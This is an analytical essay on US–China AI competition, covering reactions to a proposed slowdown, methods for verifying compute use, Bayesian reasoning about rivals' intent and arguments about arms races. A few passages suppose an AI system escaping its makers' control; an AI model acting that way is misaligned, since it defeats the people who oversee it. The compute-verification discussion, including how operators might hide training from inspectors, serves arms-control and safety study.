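On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Amodei said he was worried about losing control of AI systems, and that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

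When a reporter asked Guo about the essay, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). State newspapers went further, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial's main charge was that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. China Daily compared the three companies to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports.

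Much of this was fair, since Amodei's proposal did combine a slowdown with restrictions on China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was also limiting China's access to compute. But Amodei could sincerely fear both powerful AI and a Chinese lead, so his wish to stay ahead does not show that his worries about safety were a pretence.

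Other Chinese critics suspected business motives. Xiao Qian pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away. Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), noted that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding compute and releasing new models. That is a reasonable objection to a promise that has so far required little sacrifice, and it differs from the claim that the American government was behind the calls.

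Trump rejected efforts to slow AI down, calling them a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Beijing could therefore see an American company asking for restraint and an American president refusing it. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who thought both positions were meant to contain China and preserve American dominance.

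These experts were right that Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to stay ahead of China. But they interpreted both slowing down and refusing to slow down as containment, which resembles Dulles's assumption that the Soviet Union acted in bad faith. Because the experts were speaking to a state newspaper, they may have said what suited it.

It can also be hard to tell whom an official was answering. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that Washington wanted technological hegemony, but the Associated Press story carried by ABC News connects the ministry's accusations to the separate dispute over distillation. If the AP is right, the ministry was responding to American security agencies, not Amodei, and the only official reply to the essay was Guo's milder one.

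Chinese officials shared some of the fears that state newspapers were dismissing. On 14 September, two days after the essay, China published an updated safety framework warning that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. Amodei had given the same reason for caution. The China Daily editorial also said the two countries should cooperate wherever neither could manage the consequences alone, and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. But that weekend Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back others' innovation.

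### China's proposals for global rules

Beijing has its own plans for governing AI. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Xi has since called for rules that give developing countries more say. In July 2026 he gave the opening speech at a conference in Shanghai. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) presents the speech as a plan for a just and equitable system.

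A day earlier, a journalist from CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, had asked the ministry about critics who thought China was using the conference to win over developing countries and dominate AI. The journalist added that The Economist had called China's freely available models a trap. The exchange, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), is poor evidence of what American officials think, because the journalist named only The Economist, a British magazine. A state broadcaster may also choose a question to give the spokesman a chance to reject foreign criticism.

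The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is better evidence. In a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It published the plan three days before China proposed the new organisation, so American officials distrusted Chinese work on global rules before they had seen that proposal.

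China has ordinary reasons to want a larger role in writing AI rules. Its companies sell AI systems in many developing countries and would gain from standards that suit their products, just as American companies would gain from American standards. Chinese leaders may also think it unfair that a few rich countries decide how everyone else uses AI. An expansionist China could make the same proposals to gain influence, and the White House opposed them without needing to decide which kind of state it was facing.

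## What can a data centre or a chip purchase reveal about intent?

An official deciding whether a new data centre is dangerous has to judge what its owners want from it. Some of the available evidence shows capacity (how much computing a country could do), less shows use (what the chips are running), and very little shows purpose (what a government or company wants the results for).

In the table below, outsiders can gather the first five kinds of evidence without the rival's permission. The last four need its cooperation.

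| Evidence | Capacity | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | No | No |
| Power supply | Yes, roughly | Only that something is running | No |
| Customs and sales records | Yes, apart from smuggled chips | No | Hints, from who the buyer is |
| Company spending | Roughly | No | Hints, from whether customers could repay it |
| Announcements | Only what someone plans | Only what someone claims | Only what someone claims |
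| Declarations | A claim to check | A claim to check | A claim that is hard to check |
| Chip registries | Yes, with locations | No | No |
| Inspections | Yes, at known sites | Partly | Hints, from interviews |
| Hardware checks | Yes, for known chips | Yes, if they work | Hints, from the data and tests |

### What outsiders can see

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because its chips produce so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a site must be to blend in. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That looks odd from above, since only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital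 or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from one program for spotting data centres, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Electricity records offer another check, because data centres draw power steadily day and night while most offices and shops don't. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, and a state might keep a secret site off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

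Analysts can often trace chips to a buyer without finding out where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings that housed 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

Announcements and spending plans are easier to find but can mislead even about capacity. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), from the private intelligence company Strider, cites a count of more than 250 Chinese AI data centres, including sites that had only been announced. The report presents this infrastructure as serving both economic change and military modernisation. That may well be Beijing's policy, but the count isn't evidence of it, because it would be the same if almost every site served shops and factories.

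According to *Wuhan's AI Development*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Wuhan is spreading AI through its businesses and daily life to improve production, supervise how people interact and help AI develop into AGI. Counting the city's chips would not show how many serve each stated aim.

### Training and serving on the same chips

Training a model and serving customers can share hardware because both consist mostly of the same arithmetic. When a model answers a question (inference), the chips combine the user's text with billions of stored numbers called weights. In training, the chips also compare the output with a target, calculate how each weight contributed to the error and adjust the weights slightly. A company could serve customers during the day and train a new model on the same chips at night, and its building and purchase orders would look the same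 for either use.

Metering a whole building's power use does little to show whether it is running AI, because climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for long periods (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Much finer measurements look more promising. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their method distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The step in which the chip adjusts the model's weights was especially easy to recognise.

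If a method like this mistook inference for training 3 per cent of the time, inspectors who used it on 10,000 chips that were only serving customers would get about 300 false alarms in each five-second sweep. Repeating the sweep would help if the errors were random, but some ordinary programs might look like training every time.

The 97 per cent figure also comes from undisguised programs. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that researchers had not systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion, though they have since begun to. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings while trying to pass training off as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses sensors already inside the chips and tests them against operators who try to fool the system. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*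 (2026) addressed the related problem of checking a chip's electric current against what its owner says it is running.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that a large fraction of this work is inference. Even if a detector perfectly identified what the chips were running, an inspector could find that most were running inference while the company was training its next model.

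A model's purpose is even harder to determine. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's. Inspectors could watch every step of its training and still not know which use its owners intended.

### When companies and the state are close

Jervis was concerned with telling defence from attack, but with AI, observers first have to tell civilian work from military work. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls the ease of doing this "dual-use distinguishability". When it is low, an expansionist state can pass off military work as civilian, and a security seeker has trouble proving that its civilian work is not military.

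Kot's Oxford thesis argues that distinguishability, which most researchers have treated as a property of the technology, also depends on the country. The thesis points to how far a country's companies must put the state's aims ahead of their own, and how far its civilian and military industries share technology, factories and staff. A chip order from a company that can refuse the army's requests is therefore less worrying than the same order from one that can't.

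Observers can try to judge each company separately by looking at who owns it and how often it sells to the army. But a blacklisted company may reappear under another name, and checking takes time. If observers think companies often do this, they may start to treat the whole country as suspect.

In Kot's account, American export controls had since the 1990s allowed sales to civilian users in China and blocked those that would directly help the Chinese military. As Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the armed forces closer together, American officials found that distinction harder to maintain, and in October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country. A Chinese chatbot company with no military customers then had little way to show that its purchases would not help the military.

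The same reasoning gives Beijing grounds to distrust American data centres. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are even more entangled in American defence innovation than in China's. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helps bring commercial inventions into the armed forces. Chinese officials have seen the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s.

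Kot studied only one case and warns against drawing too neat a contrast between the two economies. It is also hard to tell whether links between Chinese companies and the army made American officials distrust China, or whether officials began to notice those links because they already distrusted it. Kot observes that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking troubles Washington less than China's technological rise, which suggests that technology alone does not explain the fear. But Washington has little reason to fear Taiwan, however closely Taiwanese companies work with Taiwan's army.

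### What cooperation could add

Two governments that wanted to limit AI could let each other see more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that each side's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. Nuclear inspectors already do both, measuring the material a state has declared and separately trying to make sure that it has no secret facilities (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

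A chip registry would help inspectors check that a country has declared all its chips. They could check random samples of registered chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with the help of location checks like those Senator Cotton proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for new chips because so few companies can make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Chips already sold are harder to trace.

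At known sites, inspectors could count chips, check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, and interview staff. Hardware checks could show what the chips were doing. Chips could sign a record of each job they ran, and devices on the cables between them could copy a sample of the traffic. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on their own computers to see whether the results matched.

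*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such records could show that a company had not secretly trained a large model on its known chips. If the records of its declared jobs account for all the work the data centre could have done, it had no capacity left for a hidden one. In a 30-day month, for example, 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors' measurements could be off by 4 per cent, the owner could hide 288,000 chip-hours, enough to keep 400 chips busy all month. That may not matter if training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips, but it would if 400 were enough.

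Much of the equipment for checking compliance does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues believe that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until engineers make a lot of progress. Security features inside chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and spies much sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

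### Openness against secrecy

The records that could best show what a country's chips were doing are also among those it most wants to protect, because they might expose a model's weights, its developers' methods and their customers' data. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to pry into both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading governments and companies agree on standards, such as using separate hardware, to make military AI recognisable.

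Some engineers want to let inspectors check records without reading them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the owner keeps the records and gives inspectors only a signed hash of each one, a short code computed from the record. In practice nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, but changing the record changes the hash. Inspectors can later choose records at random, which the owner must put into a secure computer for testing. The hashes show whether the owner has altered those records in the meantime. If the computer reports only whether the records passed, the owner discloses very little.

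Both sides would still have to trust the secure computer and the monitoring devices, which could contain hidden spying tools. Baker and colleagues propose that governments agree on simple designs and take random samples apart. Chinese regulators, who already suspected Nvidia's chips of containing backdoors, would probably be even warier of American devices built solely for monitoring.

A list of data centres could also be used to choose military targets, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A government that refuses inspection may simply be protecting trade secrets, so a refusal does not clearly reveal its intent.

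### Showing that no hidden site exists

Inspectors can examine a declared data centre, but they cannot search every building in a country for secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail by missing these secret sites. They estimate that around a million AI chips could be unaccounted for worldwide. Most sites with at least 10,000 H100s should be detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but observers cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The problem will grow as better methods let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

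In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a treaty violator could hide a training run with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They think a violator would be more likely to build underground or disguise a site as an ordinary factory. The builders could manage power and cooling underwater, but not repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many faults in such clusters need someone to replug or clean a part. The builders would also need specialised shipyards and cable-laying vessels that satellites could track.

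People may be harder to hide than chips. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might talk. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a cheat who spreads a training run across many small sites. That would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that nobody reported it. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to be optimistic about enforcing one. But a government can choose a few loyal people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer if AI takes over more of the engineering.

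Barnett and Scher (2025), who also work at MIRI, judge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments can probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as the leading models need many thousands of chips. They warn that this could change.

No inspection system will remove all doubt, so governments must decide how much to accept. In the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty rather than technical calculations. The two sides settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

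### How much a buildout should change an observer's mind

Evidence about capacity can still say something about purpose, but usually not much. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is either racing for dominance or building for ordinary commercial reasons. In its odds form, the rule is:

New odds of racing = old odds × (chance of the evidence from a racer ÷ chance of the evidence from a commercial builder)

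The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence fits both explanations equally well, and the observer should not change his mind.

Suppose a racer would announce a large buildout with a probability of 0.9 and a commercial builder with a probability of 0.7. The announcement should then multiply an observer's odds that the builder is racing by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. If he begins with a 30 per cent suspicion, his odds rise from about 0.43 to 0.55, which is a probability of about 36 per cent, so he should become only slightly more suspicious. Someone who began at 70 per cent should move to 75 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same announcement, and they still disagree mostly because they began with different suspicions.

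Now suppose the first observer thinks a commercial builder would announce such a project with a probability of only 0.2. The likelihood ratio becomes 4.5, and his suspicion rises from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent. He may be right about how racers behave, but if the true probability for a commercial builder is 0.7, he has underestimated the innocent explanation. An American official could make this mistake by forgetting how many customers a Chinese cloud company has.

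The mistake grows when several announcements arrive. After three, an observer who treats each as separate evidence and uses the correct ratio would go from 30 per cent to about 48 per cent. One who uses 4.5 would reach 97 per cent. Even 48 per cent may be too high, because a single rise in demand for AI could lead three companies to build at once. The second and third announcements would then add little evidence to the first.

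Rare evidence can be much more informative. Suppose a racer would build a large site with soldiers at the gate and no paying customers with a probability of 0.3, and a commercial builder would do so with a probability of 0.02. A racer is then 15 times as likely to build one, so an observer who initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the builder was a racer should raise that to about 87 per cent after seeing the site. The site is strong evidence because commercial builders would almost never build one, even though most racers would not either.

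### The consistency test

Anyone who becomes more suspicious when a rival announces a buildout has to become less suspicious when it doesn't. In the first example, a racer would stay silent with a probability of 0.1 and a commercial builder with a probability of 0.3. Silence should therefore lower a 30 per cent suspicion to 12.5 per cent. The observer expects an announcement 76 per cent of the time, and the average of his two possible conclusions is where he began:

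0.76 × 35.5% + 0.24 × 12.5% = 30%

If an observer would become more suspicious whether or not he found a buildout, he is not learning from what he finds and should have been more suspicious before he looked.

The test is especially useful for someone who reacts strongly. The observer whose estimate jumped to 66 per cent should have lowered it to about 5 per cent if the rival had announced nothing. If he can't imagine being that reassured by silence, he doesn't really believe his figure of 0.2.

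If racers tend to hide their work, silence can be a reasonable cause for alarm, but an open announcement then has to be reassuring. An observer can also consistently treat an announcement as evidence of open racing and silence as evidence of concealed racing, as long as the overall probability they assign to racing does not rise in both cases.

By the same arithmetic, failing to find a hidden site is strong evidence that none exists only if the search was likely to find one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden site, and his agencies search and find nothing. If they would find such a site nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the site is so small that they would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

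Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in the newsletter post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a vast military complex under construction in the Chinese capital could conceal a data centre for AGI. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, and adds that a covert programme would hide the evidence. That is reasonable, but if he would have found nothing either way, his search can't count for or against the idea. His suspicion then depends on the complex's size, tight security and signs of underground building, all of which would also fit the command centre he thinks it probably is. He would fail the consistency test only if he treated the lack of evidence as a sign of a cover-up, as American analysts did with Iraq.

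## Is the US–China AI contest a spiral, or is the suspicion justified?

Beijing has good reason to think that Washington wants to dominate AI, because American leaders say so openly. Washington has weaker evidence for its main fear, that Beijing is racing to build AGI. But a government may seek dominance out of ambition or fear. AI could also become so powerful that two peaceful governments would race even if they understood each other perfectly.

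### The case for a spiral

In a spiral, each government thinks it is only protecting itself. Washington called its November 2026 chip controls necessary for national security, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. Chinese officials saw them as an attempt to hold their country back.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian finds many features of Herz's security dilemma in this contest. Xiao writes that no binding treaty governs AI, neither country trusts the other's intentions, and their security measures have left everyone less secure. Xiao criticises American policy more than Chinese policy, but acknowledges that Chinese programmes such as "Made in China 2025" made Americans more wary.

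China's published plans suggest that it is less intent on building AGI than Americans fear, as we would expect if the contest is a spiral. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative is meant to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less like a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

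Published plans can't rule out a secret AGI programme, because a government would leave it out of them. Concentrating the country's compute in one project would be harder to hide, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do that. Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

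China's shortage of chips and capital may explain some of this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips. If so, they might bet more heavily on AGI once they had more chips.

### Who gained from the race story

American companies have often cited a race with China when asking for money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

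Transformer follows this argument through later campaigns. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill, which would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

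Companies also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat for their own benefit. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States invented and spread almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence.

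Companies can profit from a true warning, so the lobbying does not rule out that China is racing. The two accounts of the lobbying are also less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the study behind much of Transformer's article. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for two of the research centres that appear to have shaped Biden's chip policy.

Even a false story could start a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai gave a small sign of this, saying that the White House's talk of dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

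### Why racing may defeat itself

The usual argument for an American race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, is that it would let its first owner overpower everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it is a reason not to race.

They start from two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs. The first is that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, ASI would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match gradual improvement, and overcome those rivals' nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

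But a Chinese government that understood all this would see an American ASI project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Washington could avoid that danger in three ways, none of them attractive:

- Beijing might not understand what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing and Washington would have no reason to race either.
- Washington might hide the project, which would be very difficult at that size.
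- Beijing might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Espionage makes things worse for the leading country. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, Beijing has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers for a country that avoids war. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden leap in its abilities would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and elected leaders, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

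They conclude that two rational governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if each expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a race by both sides 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the choices are worth:

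Hold back: 10p

Race: 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth. A government could therefore hold back even if it strongly doubted its rival. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

The result depends heavily on how much worse it is to lose a race than to take part in one. If a government thinks being left behind means conquest and values it at −80 instead of 0, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival is holding back before it does the same. If it also thinks a race by both sides would be nearly as disastrous, at −70, the required certainty falls to about 56 per cent. Someone who fears Chinese rule far more than war or runaway AI can accept the logic of the trust dilemma and still want to race.

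Katzke and Futerman also assume that China and the United States are security seekers, so their argument can't show that either is one. If either valued dominance above mutual restraint, it would race even against a rival it knew was holding back. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want America to lead in AI for economic reasons and don't expect superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman's hopes for inspection also look optimistic. They expected an ASI project to stand out from civilian work because it would need the very largest data centres, but companies now build enormous data centres for paying customers. They themselves noted that better methods, or training spread across several sites, could make such a project harder to spot.

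### The case for suspicion

Chinese officials can think that the United States wants to stay ahead without holding a bad-faith image of it. The White House began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for "global dominance". The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence", his name for AI. He also said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

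*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new US restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect that same day. Back in Washington, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

When Trump's officials talk about winning the AI race, they don't always mean military dominance. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which sounds more like market share. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close. But after seeing Washington cut off its chips, Beijing would not want to depend on American technology for everything else.

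Some influential Americans have been more explicit. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagined a group of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then offering authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they became democracies. Amodei does not speak for the American government, but a Chinese official could reasonably see his plan as a threat to Communist Party rule.

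American suspicion also has a basis. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and called for closer ties between civilian and military AI research. Kot's thesis showed how such ties make it hard for a Chinese company to prove that its work is harmless. These ties give Washington reason to expect that the Chinese military will benefit from civilian advances, though they don't show what China would do with a stronger military.

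There is some evidence that China wants AGI too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they hope to build it, and CSET found AGI among the aims of Wuhan's AI programme. Beijing's enthusiasm for robots is also compatible with wanting AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, so a factory robot could be both a practical use of AI and a step towards AGI.

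This evidence shows Chinese interest in AGI more clearly than a race to build it. Chinese companies could pursue AGI for profit, as American ones do, while their government prioritizes factories. The suspicion of a hidden national effort, like Webster's theory about the military complex in Beijing, still rests mostly on speculation about what such an effort might look like.

Xi sounded far more cooperative than Trump in Shenzhen. He told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July, Xi had said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". But China is behind in advanced chips, so it would gain from sharing technology and from rules that restrained the leading country. Even an ambitious China could therefore say the same things while it is behind.

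Trump and Xi did reach some agreement at their summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans would always take part in military decisions involving AI, and Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. Zhu Feng, a scholar in Nanjing, did not expect the friendly summit to change America's decision to compete with China, while Kuo Yu-jen in Taiwan thought that Beijing's goal was to drag things out and keep talking.

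### Racing without a mistake

Van Evera put tragic spirals, in which neither side misunderstands the other, in a separate category. For spirals caused by blunders, he suggested remedies such as teaching an honest history of one's own country and studying what the rival cares about, but he suggested none for tragic spirals.

Even if Washington and Beijing each knew for certain that the other wanted only security, they might still race, because each would know only what the other's present leaders want, not what their successors will want. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he limited his assurance to their time in office, saying they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

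Trump has about two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls on chips. Xi could believe everything Trump told him and still prepare for the next president. Americans who trusted Xi, who is 73, would still have to think about his successor.

The risk that a peaceful government will give way to an expansionist one matters more if its lead in AI lasts. If the chance of such a change is 5 per cent each year, the chance that it will happen during a two-year lead is about 10 per cent. Over a 30-year lead, it is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.95^30). A rival could perhaps accept the first risk but not the second, even if it had judged the present government correctly.

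In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of one country taking over the world with superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. They point out that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt this would happen now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But leaders might risk war if they saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

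Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a security seeker could decide to race. The United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which it considers just as disastrous, so it goes ahead. Washington has not misjudged China in this example, and knowing that Xi is peaceful would change its decision only if that knowledge lowered its estimate of the risk from China to below 10 per cent. The example leaves out the chance that China would attack to stop the project, which would make going ahead less attractive.

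Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that racing could also make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

The argument for a tragic race depends on whether AI can provide a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it can. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never test such a plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its computers off any network. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could fall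 behind in AI and still be safe from invasion.

But leaders may not agree with Fearon. Karl Mueller, another contributor, thinks stability depends on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. If they race for an advantage that doesn't exist, the race does result from misperception, but of the technology rather than of each other. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would do little to correct that.

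The risk of waiting to see who comes to power in China also depends on how quickly a future leader could build a dangerous system after breaking an agreement. If it took two years, American agencies noticed within six months, and American companies could catch up in a year, Washington could safely wait. Waiting would be too risky if the system might be ready in a few weeks.

### What would tell the explanations apart

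Each explanation leads to different expectations about how a government will behave.

| | Spiral from misperception | Expansionist rival | Tragic race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its effort respond to the other side's? | Yes, and it slows when the other side slows | Partly, but it would build anyway | Yes, though it may not dare to slow |
| Would it accept verified parity? | Yes, if it trusted the checks | No, or only until it could get ahead | Only if neither side could break out quickly |
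| Does its programme continue after the threat recedes? | It slows once the government notices | Yes | Often yes, because the threat could return |

By verified parity I mean an arrangement in which each side can confirm that neither is ahead.

 

On the first test, government policy has responded to the rival more clearly than company spending has. American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, much of it to serve customers and pursue AGI. They would probably have built many of these centres even if China had no AI industry.

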